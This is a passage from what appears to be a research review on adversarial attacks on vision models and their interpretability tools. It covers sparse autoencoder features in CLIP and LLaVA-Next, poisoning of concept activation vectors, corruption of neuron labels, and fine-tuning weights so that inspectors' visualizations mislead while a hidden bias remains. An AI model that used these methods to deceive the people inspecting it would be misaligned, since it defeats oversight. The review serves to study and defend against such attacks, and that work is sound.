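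Bereska and colleagues then applied it to ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep layers. The increase in the deep layers disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. In smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the effect showed a similar dependence on spare capacity. Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features when these networks had two classes to tell apart, but cut it by as much as 60% when they had ten. They conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't.

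This contradicts the idea that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but not necessarily the ImageNet result. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-18 is a small network for it, so Bereska and colleagues would probably expect features to be dropped. The two measures can also give different results for the same network. Suppose adversarial training changes a layer from using 1,000 features overall, 40 at a time, to using 2,000 features, 20 at a time. A TopK autoencoder with $K=32$ may then have a lower error, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition, while $F$ rises.

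The fourfold increase is also less alarming than it sounds because it is relative to the ordinary network. If a layer with 512 neurons went from 50 effective features to 200, all 200 could still have directions at right angles to each other. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ depends on the quality of the autoencoder. They recommend using $F$ to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

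### Which features survive adversarial training

Both studies compare totals, and a lower error or a higher count doesn't show which features were kept. Each autoencoder also learns its own dictionary, so feature 17 of the ordinary network has no particular relation to feature 17 of the robust one. No published study appears to have matched or labeled individual dictionary features across ordinary and robust versions of the same vision model. Bereska and colleagues list such a comparison as future work, and Elimadi calls for autoencoders on real networks as the next step after the toy experiment in which the weak features disappeared.

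The tools exist. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a way to learn one set of concepts for several vision models, and mentions crosscoders, which do something similar for one model before and after fine-tuning. For an ordinary and a robust network, a joint dictionary would rebuild both sets of activations from the same code $a$:

$$\hat v_{\text{ord}} = D_{\text{ord}}\,a, \qquad \hat v_{\text{rob}} = D_{\text{rob}}\,a.$$

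Each feature then has one direction in each network. If feature $j$'s column is close to zero in $D_{\text{rob}}$ but not in $D_{\text{ord}}$, the robust network probably lacks that feature. One could then look at the images that activate it most, and attack it in the ordinary network to test whether it is brittle.

A feature's disappearance alone would be poor evidence that it was brittle, though, because adversarial training could also remove a feature that was meaningful and helped against attacks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that adversarial training with larger budgets tends to eliminate features that several classes share, as cars and trucks might share wheels. More of these features disappear late in training, when networks start to do worse under attack on new images. According to the paper, this loss is harmful because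 it leaves the network fewer features to draw on.

The features also may not match one to one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) cites evidence that robust and ordinary networks have highly entangled features, and that many useful brittle features can together make up a robust one. In that case, a robust feature's counterpart would be a group of ordinary features, and searching for the single closest direction would make the robust feature wrongly appear new.

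Two studies give indirect evidence of how much adversarial training changes a model's features. The small changes in weight direction that Allen-Zhu and Li measured suggest that most features survive in a cleaner form. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) suggests a larger change. It compares models by whether their internal evidence for a category rises and falls together from image to image. Across nine robust ImageNet models, those with similar adversarial training had an average similarity of 0.69 to each other but were much less similar to ordinary models. The robust models also differed from recordings of macaque visual cortex, so robustness hadn't made them more like a biological visual system. The two studies' results are compatible if small changes to many features add up, or if the robust models keep the old features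 but weight them differently.

Pictures of individual neurons don't resolve this. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) shows neurons that an ordinary ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained with a budget of 3 use for randomly chosen ImageNet classes. It doesn't pair neurons across the two networks, so a reader can compare their general appearance but can't see how adversarial training changes a single feature.

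## CLIP and vision-language models under attack

In an appendix to their study of interference, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether dictionary features in CLIP carry an attack or only accompany it. They replaced the attacked activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and checked whether the model still got the image wrong. This is a more direct test than counting active features in an attacked ResNet-18, which can't distinguish the two cases.

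### Passing an attack through the dictionary

Stevinson and colleagues tested a 12-layer CLIP image encoder (ViT-B/32) that picks the right ImageNet class for about 70% of photographs without training on that task. They used the public dictionaries from Joseph and colleagues, which have 49,152 features for 768 activations. They generated 10,000 pairs, each containing an original image and a successfully attacked version of it, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02, or about 5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. They then inserted an autoencoder at one layer at a time, passed its reconstruction to the next layer, and recorded the final classification. Images with random noise served as a control.

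| Accuracy | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, autoencoder inserted | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked images, autoencoder inserted | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Noisy images, no autoencoder | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Noisy images, autoencoder inserted | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

Without an autoencoder, accuracy is 100% on the clean images and 0% on the attacked ones, because the experiment used only pairs in which the attack had worked.

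Reconstructing the attacked image's activations from the dictionary mostly didn't restore accuracy, so the reconstruction alone carries enough of the change to fool CLIP. If the attack had acted only through the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained, the reconstruction would have removed it. The unexplained part might also be enough to fool CLIP. One could test this by adding the attacked image's unexplained part to the *clean* image's reconstruction and checking whether the answer changes.

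These dictionaries are barely sparse, so we can't conclude that a few active features account for the attack. Joseph and colleagues released several sets for this encoder. In the set trained on all tokens, about 720 to 2,070 features are active per token in the residual stream, depending on the layer. At most 768 independent directions are enough to describe a vector of 768 numbers exactly, so a code this dense could reproduce almost any change, adversarial or not.

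An even simpler explanation for the results at the earlier layers is that the autoencoder may have replaced only one of the 50 vectors CLIP processes. CLIP cuts the image into 49 patches and processes one vector for each, plus an extra vector called the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches and supplies the final output. Some of the dictionaries cover only the CLS token, and the appendix doesn't say which ones the test used. If it used those, the attack could bypass an autoencoder inserted at layer 2 and reach the output through the other 49 vectors. The CLS token has also gathered little information by layer 2. Only 2.5% of the features in its dictionary for that layer ever fire, about 1,250, and more than half of these fire on a typical image.

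The drop in clean accuracy at layer 11 suggests that the test did use the CLS dictionaries. Joseph and colleagues scored each autoencoder on a scale where deleting the activations gives 0% and leaving them unchanged gives 100%. At layer 11, the ReLU dictionary for the CLS token scores 84% and the one for all tokens scores 98%. The 11% at layer 11 is probably the most informative figure in the table, because this is the last layer and the attack can no longer bypass the CLS token.

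Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders might filter out some adversarial noise. But the layer 11 autoencoder also turns 14% of the correct answers on clean images into wrong ones, so it could also return some attacked images to the right class by chance. Adding a random error as large as the reconstruction error would show how often this happens. A sparser dictionary would also make a stronger test, because attacks that still worked after it was applied would depend on only a few features. The same collection has a TopK dictionary for the CLS token that keeps 64 features, explains 84% of the variance at layer 11 and slightly lowers CLIP's loss on clean images.

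### Which features change

The appendix also compares the set of features active on the original image, $A$, with the set active on the attacked or noisy version, $B$. One measure is the overlap, the number of features in both sets. The other is the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If each image activates 500 features and they share 400, the overlap is 400 and the Jaccard similarity is $400/600 \approx 0.67$. We need the Jaccard similarity because the overlap tends to grow when more features are active, even if the two sets are no more alike. Stevinson and colleagues counted features with activations above 0.1, to pick out strong activations, and again above 0.001, to include weak ones.

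The appendix plots the comparisons for several layers without stating a finding, and it describes the investigation as preliminary. So it doesn't establish that attacks replace more of the active features than noise does. Neither measure accounts for how strongly a feature fires. A feature that rises from 0.2 to 5 leaves the Jaccard similarity unchanged, while one that rises from 0.0009 to 0.0011 can lower it.

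Random noise is also a weak control. Its effects mostly cancel, as with the diffuse pixel weights discussed earlier, so noise of the same size in pixels moves the activations much less than an attack does. Comparing attacks with noise strong enough to move the activations equally far would show whether attacks target particular features or just cause a large disturbance.

### An attack on LLaVA-Next

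In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) looked for the change in LLaVA-Next, a later version of LLaVA. Their autoencoders take the language model's residual stream as input, not the CLIP encoder's. They are much sparser than the CLIP dictionaries, with an average of 5 out of 32,000 features active at a time.

These dictionaries describe ordinary changes in an image's subject well. Rajaram and colleagues subtracted the average activations for one ImageNet class from those for another and added the difference, called a steering vector, to the image tokens. When they steered an image of hay bales on a farm toward "pizza", for example, the model described a picnic. About 20 dictionary features were enough to approximate such a vector and get nearly the same effect. The features with positive weights responded to images of the target class, and those with negative weights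 responded to images of the original class.

They hoped that the dictionary would explain an adversarial attack in the same way. Using PGD and a single prompt, they changed the pixels to make the model favor a target class over the original one. The resulting change in activations was usually spread across hundreds of features. The features that changed most looked random and had no visible relation to the target class. The attacks were also hard to study because they often failed when the prompt changed.

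The 20 features and the hundreds are hard to compare directly. A steering vector is an average over many images, which removes most of what is specific to any one image. Rajaram and colleagues also found the 20 features with an optimizer that searched for a sparse approximation, whereas the encoder doesn't search for one when it processes an attacked image. They don't report running the optimizer on the change caused by an attack. An image also occupies hundreds of tokens in LLaVA-Next, so one changed feature per token could add up to hundreds, and it is unclear from the appendix whether the count is per token or per image. The appendix also has no count for random noise or for two different photographs of the same class.

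The attack failed on other prompts, though. If it had made the model represent a banana where there was a truck, the model should have mentioned a banana in answer to other questions too. It seems more likely that the attack exploited the path from the image to one particular answer.

### Three readings of a dense change

A dense change with no recognizable theme could have at least three causes. The attack may shift many meaningful features, each by too little to notice. It may activate brittle features with no meaning that people recognize. Or the encoder may incorrectly indicate that features have changed because the activations are unlike any it was trained on.

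The first reading can explain why the features that change most look random. Suppose the target class trails the original by 5 points. The attack raises 400 features by 0.05 each, and each unit of these features adds 0.3 points to the target's margin. Together they add 6 points, enough for the target to overtake the original. The attack also raises one unrelated feature by 3, but each unit of that feature adds only 0.01 points, for a gain of 0.03. A list sorted by size of change puts the unrelated feature first, although it contributes almost nothing.

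Experiments on older image classifiers show that a dense change can also have a fairly simple cause. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) measured how attacks on five ImageNet networks changed the activations in a deep layer. For PGD attacks on a ResNet-18, about 59 of the 512 principal components accounted for half the variance of the change, and about 298 accounted for 90%. They then split the positive part of the change into three components, using a method that rebuilds data as a sum of non-negative parts. Moving the clean activations along one or two of these components lowered the original class's probability and raised the target's, though more slowly than the full change did.

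The components also depended mainly on the target. Attacks toward "taxi" used similar directions whether they started from a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. This is partly expected in a deep layer, where any attack toward a class has to push the activations toward those the network classifies as that class. The experiment doesn't show whether these directions respond to anything recognizable in clean photographs, so we can't tell from it whether the features are meaningful or brittle.

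The third reading follows from how autoencoders work. *Sparse coding*, like the lasso, keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for the coefficients that minimize an autoencoder's loss on each activation vector. The encoder instead computes the coefficients in one pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as giving up some precision to save computation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the encoder's coefficients can therefore differ from the best sparse code. The difference can grow on unfamiliar inputs, because the encoder learned from the combinations of features that were common in its training data.

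The insertion test on CLIP doesn't rule this out. A dictionary with 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions can produce the same vector in many ways, so a good reconstruction can come from the wrong features. Sparsity narrows the choice, but only if few enough features are active. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) cites a result that recovering $k$ active features out of $n$ takes on the order of $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions. For 64 active features, that is about 425 dimensions, which is within CLIP's 768. The layer 8 dictionary for the CLS token averages 623 active features, which would require about 2,700. These figures are rough because the rule omits a constant factor, but they suggest that the individual features in the denser codes deserve little trust.

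### Telling the readings apart

Sorting features by their effect would be more useful than sorting them by how much they change. Let $m$ be the target's score minus the original class's score, and let $d_j$ be the direction of feature $j$. For a small change, the feature's contribution to the attack is approximately

$$c_j = \big(a_j(x+\delta) - a_j(x)\big)\;\big(d_j\cdot\nabla_v m\big).$$

The second factor measures how sensitive the later layers are to the feature. The contributions add up to roughly the part of the attack that the dictionary accounts for. Since the later layers aren't linear, an experimenter should check the main contributors by resetting them to their clean values and seeing whether the model gives the right answer again.

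The next step would be to recompute the contributions with the same dictionary but with sparse coding instead of the encoder. If the number of changed features falls from hundreds to a few, and those few still reproduce the attack, then the encoder was inferring the wrong features from the activations. Checking that they reproduce the attack is necessary because the $\ell_1$ penalty can also remove small changes that are real.

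If the change stays dense, the dictionary could still be wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested autoencoders on new combinations of familiar features, using artificial data for which they knew the true features. Replacing the encoder with sparse coding did not fix the errors, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. With the true dictionary, sparse coding recovered the features almost perfectly. Their other experiments used language models, so it is unclear how far this applies to CLIP.

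For the remaining features, behavior on clean photographs would distinguish the other two interpretations. If the attack works by many small pushes, the features that contribute most should have recognizable labels that fit the two classes, and each should move only a small part of its normal range. If the attack instead relies on brittle features, those features should also predict the target class on clean photographs, but a tiny pixel change should be able to move them through much of their range.

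A version of the fixed-label experiment could test the predictive part. One would train a linear classifier to predict the target class from only the *changes* in feature activations, then apply it to the activations of unaltered photographs. Accuracy above chance would show that attacks use features that carry real information about the class, while chance accuracy would suggest either a misreading or an attack of the kind Nakkiran built, from which a new network learns nothing useful.

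Nobody appears to have run this set of tests on a vision dictionary. Which reading is correct matters less for detecting attacks, because *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) selects features by how differently they respond to clean and attacked images, regardless of what the features mean.

### Where in the network attacks act

These tests also require a choice of layer. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared layers using features whose meaning they had fixed in advance. They had other models mark whether and where each concept on a list, such as "beard", appeared in the training images. Part of their autoencoder learned to predict these labels from a layer's activations, giving every concept a score between 0 and 1. A second part, with 36 unsupervised features, learned to reconstruct what the concepts left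 out. Because the concept scores are trained on labels, they are closer to classifier outputs than to ordinary dictionary features.

Ding and colleagues attacked a CLIP ViT-B/32 and ResNet-18s with single-step FGSM. At each layer they measured how far the distribution of concept scores moved, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. They then fine-tuned one layer at a time on a mixture of clean and attacked images, leaving the others frozen, to see where retraining helped most. One task was to classify the gender of faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the other was ImageNet. For CLIP, the results were:

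| CLIP layer | CelebA: shift in scores | CelebA: accuracy gained under attack | ImageNet: shift in scores | ImageNet: accuracy gained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 17.6 points | 0.070 | 16.5 points |
| 2 | 0.137 | 10.0 | 0.065 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 17.0 | 0.067 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 0.160 | 13.0 | 0.052 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 10.3 | 0.051 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 0.121 | 6.8 | 0.053 | 16.1 |
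| 11 | 0.119 | 4.3 | 0.048 | 13.5 |

In CLIP, the concept scores shifted most in the early and middle layers. In the ResNet-18s, they shifted most in the last layer tested, where the distance on CelebA was 0.109, compared with 0.066 in the earliest. The ResNet pattern agrees with Mikriukov and colleagues' finding that attacked and clean activations grow less alike with depth.

Layers with larger shifts usually gained more from fine-tuning, though Ding and colleagues say they consistently did. The rank correlation between shift and gain is between 0.79 and 0.94 across the four combinations of model and dataset, each with only six or seven layers. On ImageNet, layer 14 of the ResNet-18 had the third-largest shift but the second-smallest gain.

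Layer size could also explain the ResNet match. The last convolution of a ResNet-18 has about 2.4 million weights and the fifth has about 37,000, so fine-tuning a later layer can change more. CLIP's transformer layers are all the same size, so its CelebA result is the best evidence that the shift in scores locates a weakness.

A large shift in an early layer could still reflect an error in the concept scores, because the component that produces them was trained on clean images and, like an ordinary encoder, can fail on attacked ones. The early layers also don't respond to attacks in one consistent way. At CLIP's layer 0, attacks raised the scores' entropy, which measures how spread out they are, from 0.249 to 0.320 on CelebA but lowered it from 0.225 to 0.171 on ImageNet.

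Fine-tuning shows where a model can be repaired, which may not be where the attack damages it. To locate the damage in a transformer, an experimenter could run the model on the attacked image, replace one layer's update to the residual stream with the update from the clean image, and measure how far this restores the correct answer. The experiment is worth repeating with PGD, a multi-step attack, because resistance to single-step attacks often doesn't extend to multi-step ones.

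## Attacks aimed at features and their labels

The attacks on CLIP and LLaVA-Next targeted the model's answer, and any change in a dictionary feature was a side effect. An attacker can also target the feature itself or people's interpretation of it. The attacker can change the image whose features someone is reading, or the example images that define a concept or give a feature its label. An attacker who controls the model can change its weights. An attacker can also add a visible object to an image, which the model may detect correctly but associate with the wrong class.

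### Changing the image to move one feature

No published study appears to have run PGD directly against the dictionary features of a vision model, so the evidence is indirect. For language models, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that small changes to the input can easily shift the concepts an autoencoder detects.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test without an attacker. The test uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, and checks whether the dictionary feature matched to that attribute responds selectively and in the expected direction. In dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2, adding features could make the responses worse. A feature that passes this test could still respond to changes that people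 cannot see.

The closest thing to the missing experiment is a visualization method that Singla and Feizi (2021) call a feature attack. *Salient ImageNet* uses it to find out what individual neurons detect. The method starts from a photograph and follows the gradient to raise one neuron's activation, which exaggerates whatever the neuron responds to. In one example, a heatmap of the neuron's activation covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it. The feature attack amplified the wires, so the neuron was detecting the wires and not the cougar.

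This works because the neurons came from a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. In an ordinary network, the same procedure often produces noise, or a change too small to see. To see roughly why, suppose a neuron's activation has to rise by 5, the network takes 224 by 224 color images, and the gradient stays constant as the image changes. If the gradient has length 5, a change of length 1 is enough. Spread evenly over the 150,528 color values, this moves each by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. If adversarial training has cut the gradient's length to 0.1, the change must have length 50, or about 33 steps per value, which is easy to see.

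Size is only part of the explanation, because a large change could still look like strong static. The other part is probably that adversarial training makes some patterns useless to the network. If an attacker can cancel a pattern with a change of length 3, the network gains little by relying on it. The patterns that remain have high contrast in ordinary photographs, and people tend to notice them. Increasing a robust neuron's activation then means adding more of such a pattern to the image.

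The gradient follows the small changes to an image that raise the activation fastest. If an ordinary neuron has a meaningful core and a brittle fringe, those changes may lead into the fringe, so a noisy result doesn't prove that the neuron has no recognizable subject. The same procedure would work on a dictionary feature if the gradient were also traced back through the encoder. The size of the change needed would measure the feature's robustness, and the resulting picture would suggest what the feature responds to.

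Singla and Feizi also asked people whether what each neuron detected belonged to the class. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five neurons that contributed most to the robust network's score for that class, measured by average activation times weight. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each neuron from its top five images, the heatmaps and the feature attacks. For 160 of the 1,160 combinations of class and neuron, the majority said the neuron focused on the background or a separate object. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one such neuron.

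So a feature can be recognizable and hard to attack yet unrelated to the object the class is named after. Ordinary networks also rely on these features. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that such neurons highlight in pictures of drakes, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost more than 40 points of accuracy. It lost less than 5 points when they added noise to the regions belonging to the bird.

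### Changing the examples that define a concept

People name a dictionary's directions after training, whereas the method for finding a concept activation vector (CAV) starts with a named concept, such as stripes. The user collects pictures that show the concept and others that don't, records the activations of both sets at some layer $\ell$, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The CAV, $v$, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept.

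Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then asks whether the concept matters for a class. If $h_k$ computes the score of class $k$ from the activations $f_\ell(x)$, the sensitivity on image $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_\ell(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

A positive value of $S$ means that moving the activations a little toward "stripes" would raise the score for a class such as zebra. One version of TCAV reports the average of $S$ over images of the class, and another reports the share of those images for which $S$ is positive.

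Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the example pictures. Let $\mu$ be the average activation of some other set of images. For each example $x_i$ of the concept, PGD with 20 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert f_\ell(x_i+\delta)-\mu\rVert.$$

If $\mu$ comes from unrelated photographs, the examples no longer distinguish the concept. If it comes from a second concept, the vector turns toward that concept but keeps its original label. In the example that gave the paper its title, Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis so that their activations moved toward the average activation of honeycombed textures. TCAV then indicated that "corgi" was important to the honeycomb class in every layer they plotted. The network and the honeycomb photographs were unchanged, but the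 vector labelled "corgi" now pointed partly toward honeycombs.

The attacks also made the true association between stripes and zebras look weak. For InceptionV1, the average sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes was 0.90 in one layer and 0.66 to 0.69 in three others. Every attack compared brought it below 0.45 in all four layers, whichever layer the attack targeted. Pictures altered to attack InceptionV1 also lowered the scores in two other architectures, except in one block of a vision transformer.

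Gaussian noise on the stripe pictures lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer, which Brown and Kvinge take as a sign that these methods are brittle even without an attacker. But in the other three layers the noise lowered the score by at most 0.08. Unlike the sensitivity to attack, which was general, the sensitivity to noise depends heavily on the layer.

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used the same attack in *GCAV* to test a possible defense, which merges the vectors from many layers into one global vector and then projects it back to each layer. They altered pictures of dotted textures so that their activations in layer mixed5a of GoogleNet moved toward those of striped textures. The score here is the share of zebra images with positive sensitivity.

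| Score of "dotted" for zebra | Clean examples | Attacked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector, layer mixed5a | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Global vector, layer mixed5a | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary vector, average over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Global vector, average over layers | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Randomly chosen directions would average 0.5, because reversing a direction reverses the sign of every sensitivity. So 0.52 is no evidence that dots matter, but 0.96 looks like very strong evidence that they do. It is higher than the 0.78 average for "striped" across the layers of this network.

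The global vector resisted the attack better, but the attack was not designed for it. An attacker who knew about the merging could optimize the pictures against all the layers together. The comparison also covers only one concept and one class. Because the merging step trains the scores to vary little between layers, an attack on a single layer was bound to have less effect.

The pictures *without* the concept are a weak point too. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the vector as a random quantity that depends on which images the user happened to collect. Its simplest form is a difference between two averages,

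$$v = \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2} f_\ell\big(x_i^{\text{concept}}\big) - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1} f_\ell\big(x_i^{\text{other}}\big).$$

The average of the other images affects $v$ as much as the average of the concept examples, yet users choose the other images almost arbitrarily. Suppose one dimension of the activations stands for stripes and another for grassland. The concept examples are striped fabrics photographed indoors, with average activation $(1,0)$. If the other images are plain indoor scenes with average $(0,0)$, then $v=(1,0)$. If they are landscapes with average $(0,1)$, then $v=(1,-1)$. If the zebra score rises by 1 for each unit of stripes and by 2 for each unit of grassland, the sensitivity to "stripes" is 1 with the indoor scenes and −1 with the landscapes. Choosing different comparison images therefore reverses the sign without editing any image.

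Schnoor and colleagues used this weakness to attack a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They picked a sign for each class and optimized the vector to push the sensitivities away from that sign. The attack is a worst case that works directly in activation space. It shows how far the scores can move if the vector can point anywhere, but not that a plausible choice of images would produce such a vector.

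### Changing the images that supply a label

Altering forty images would barely change the feature directions a sparse autoencoder learns, because it learns them from a much larger set of activations. The concept labels are more vulnerable, because each feature's label usually depends on a few images.

*Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) attacks two automatic methods for labelling neurons. Network Dissection finds the places where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with regions that carry concept labels, such as "bus" or "grass". The neuron gets the label with the greatest overlap. MILAN writes a short description of the images that activate the neuron most. Both methods measure activations on a set of probe images, and the attack alters some of these images.

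Let $\bar a_s(x)$ be the neuron's average activation over the pixels that show its current concept $s$, and $\bar a_t(x)$ the same for the concept $t$ that the attacker wants. PGD then solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \bar a_s(x+\delta)-\bar a_t(x+\delta).$$

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to recognize scenes had the label "bus". The attackers altered 2,532 of the 63,296 probe images. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the overlap with buses fell to 0.10, and with 3/255 the label changed to "bed", with an overlap of 0.17. Altering 800 of 36,500 images also changed MILAN's description from buses to beds.

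The table gives the percentage of neurons that Srivastava and colleagues relabelled under Network Dissection, for an early and a late layer of each network.

| Layer | Any new label, 2/255 | Any new label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, early | 47.7 | 52.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| VGG-16, last | 70.6 | 96.1 | 49.0 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, early | 16.3 | 76.3 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
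| ResNet-50, last | 79.4 | 98.6 | 23.0 | 32.4 |

The columns for a chosen label better show what an attacker can do, because a tiny change can swap two labels that a neuron overlaps with almost equally, such as "bed" and "sofa". Giving a neuron a chosen label is harder, but it worked for about a quarter to half of the neurons in the last layers at 4/255. Labels for colors and textures were more robust than labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes and materials.

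Random noise had a smaller effect. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every probe image changed 6% of the Network Dissection labels and 29% of the MILAN descriptions in the last VGG-16 layer. The 29% probably overstates the problem, because Srivastava and colleagues counted a description as changed if an automatic similarity score fell below a cutoff, and that cutoff treats a switch from "plants" to "green grass" as a change.

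These are the closest published results to a direct attack on vision features, since PGD targets one neuron at a time in an ordinary network. They suggest that many neurons with sensible labels are easy to manipulate. They don't show whether the same is true of dictionary features, each of which combines many neurons and could be more or less stable than any one of them. The study also reports changes in labels but not in activations, so readers can't tell how much of a neuron's normal range the attacker covered.

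### Changing the weights

A company that expects an inspection could alter the model and leave the images alone. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, fine-tuned networks to give the same answers as before while changing what an inspector would see. They minimized

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{attack}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{maintain}}(\theta),$$

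where the second term keeps the network's outputs close to those of the original.

One attack targeted every channel in AlexNet's fifth layer at once, pushing each channel's activations on its ten top images toward zero. (A channel is a convolutional neuron, applied at every position in the image.) Doing this to a single channel would be trivial, since deleting the channel lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. In the channels the paper displays, other images, often of different subjects, replaced all the original top ones. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than half a point, to 56.2%.

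A second attack pushed 100 pictures of goldfish to the top of every channel in the layer. For many channels, some or all of the top ten images were then goldfish, and accuracy was 56.3%. Each channel still ranked the images in a broadly similar order. The average rank correlation with the original was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The top ten can change completely without changing most of the ranking, because the ranking covers more than a million images.

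The altered labels are not exactly false, since the goldfish images do activate the altered channels most. The experiment shows that a channel's top images are weak evidence of what it does on other images, and that networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different top images. It doesn't show that the labels in an untouched network are wrong. Nanfack and colleagues also checked whether the old behavior had moved to a different channel, and found little sign of this.

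The same method can hide a bias. The attack trained the network to give men and women similar activations on 200 neurons whose descriptions related to people. Among the 30 images that most activated one of these neurons, the balance of men and women almost doubled. But the classifier's bias barely decreased. The rates at which it correctly recognized male and female baseball players differed by 77 percentage points before the attack and 73 after.

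An inspector can also use feature visualization, which builds an image from scratch to maximize a neuron's activation. In an ordinary network, this needs constraints, such as shifting the image slightly at each step, to avoid adversarial noise. The first two attacks hardly changed these synthetic images. One channel still produced a cat-like image when most of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed goldfish, so comparing the two would have exposed the manipulation.

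*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) presents ProxPulse, an attack that changes both a channel's top photographs and its synthetic images. It raises the lowest activation found within a small distance of a chosen target image, which creates a region of high activation around the target. Photographs similar to the target then become the channel's top photographs, and gradient ascent from elsewhere also ends up in the region. With two target images, ProxPulse changed both kinds of image for nearly every channel in a layer of AlexNet, and many channels came to look alike. Accuracy fell by less than one point, and the attack also worked on ResNet-50.

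The fifth layer of AlexNet nevertheless kept most of its original behavior, with a rank correlation of 0.75. When the researchers kept only the 30% of the earlier weights that contributed most to one of its channels, the channel's original visualization largely came back. The false appearance therefore depended on weights that mattered little to the channel's normal operation. The channel resembles a neuron with a meaningful core and a brittle fringe, but here the attackers added the fringe deliberately.

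Pruning is not a reliable defense, though. Another attack, CircuitBreaker, changed which weights seemed to matter most while barely changing accuracy. These studies looked at channels and the connections between them. It is an open question whether a sparse autoencoder trained on a manipulated network would separate the original behavior from what the attack added.

### Exploiting the link from a concept to a class

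The last kind of attack can work without deceiving anyone about what a feature detects. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for visible patterns that mislead a ResNet-50 classifier. They adjusted the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, until it produced a patch that made the classifier choose a target class. The patch covered one sixteenth of the image and had to work on many photographs and in different positions, so it could not depend on the details of any single picture.

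Because the changes pass through an image generator, the patches tend to contain things people can describe, while ordinary pixel attacks mostly look like noise. The team could also train a patch to look realistic and to resemble some class other than the target. They printed the ten best of 100 such patches and photographed each one next to nine household objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%, compared with only 0.24% when they pasted in ordinary pictures of that class at the same size, so the patches exploited something stronger than a small picture of the target.

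A description of a patch could still be wrong, since the patch might work through a faint pattern that nobody noticed. Casper and colleagues tested their descriptions by replacing the patch with an ordinary photograph. One patch that made the network classify bees as flies contained colored circles, which suggested that colored balls would have the same effect. They pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original as a bee with 55% confidence, and it classified the new picture as a fly with 97% confidence.

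This copy-paste attack uses no optimized pixels, so a hidden pattern is a much less likely explanation for its success. But the evidence is selective. For most of the attacks, the team tried up to ten natural images as patches and showed the six of 50 photographs on which the attack raised confidence most. This shows that such combinations exist and that a person can find them, but not how often a pasted object will fool the network.

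People would easily recognize the traffic light, and a dictionary feature for traffic lights might respond to it correctly. Such a feature could also pass every test with an attack of 8/255 per pixel. The mistake lies in how the later layers process colored circles near a bee. The formal definition of a robust feature doesn't cover this case, because pasting in an object changes the image far more than any of the budgets allow. Written words can mislead CLIP in a similar way. Finding such errors in a dictionary would require examining each feature's effect on the class scores across many kinds of image, since that effect may depend on what else is in the picture. The patches that produced "fly" looked different when the starting images showed traffic lights instead of bees.

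## Feature stability under retraining, corruption and new data

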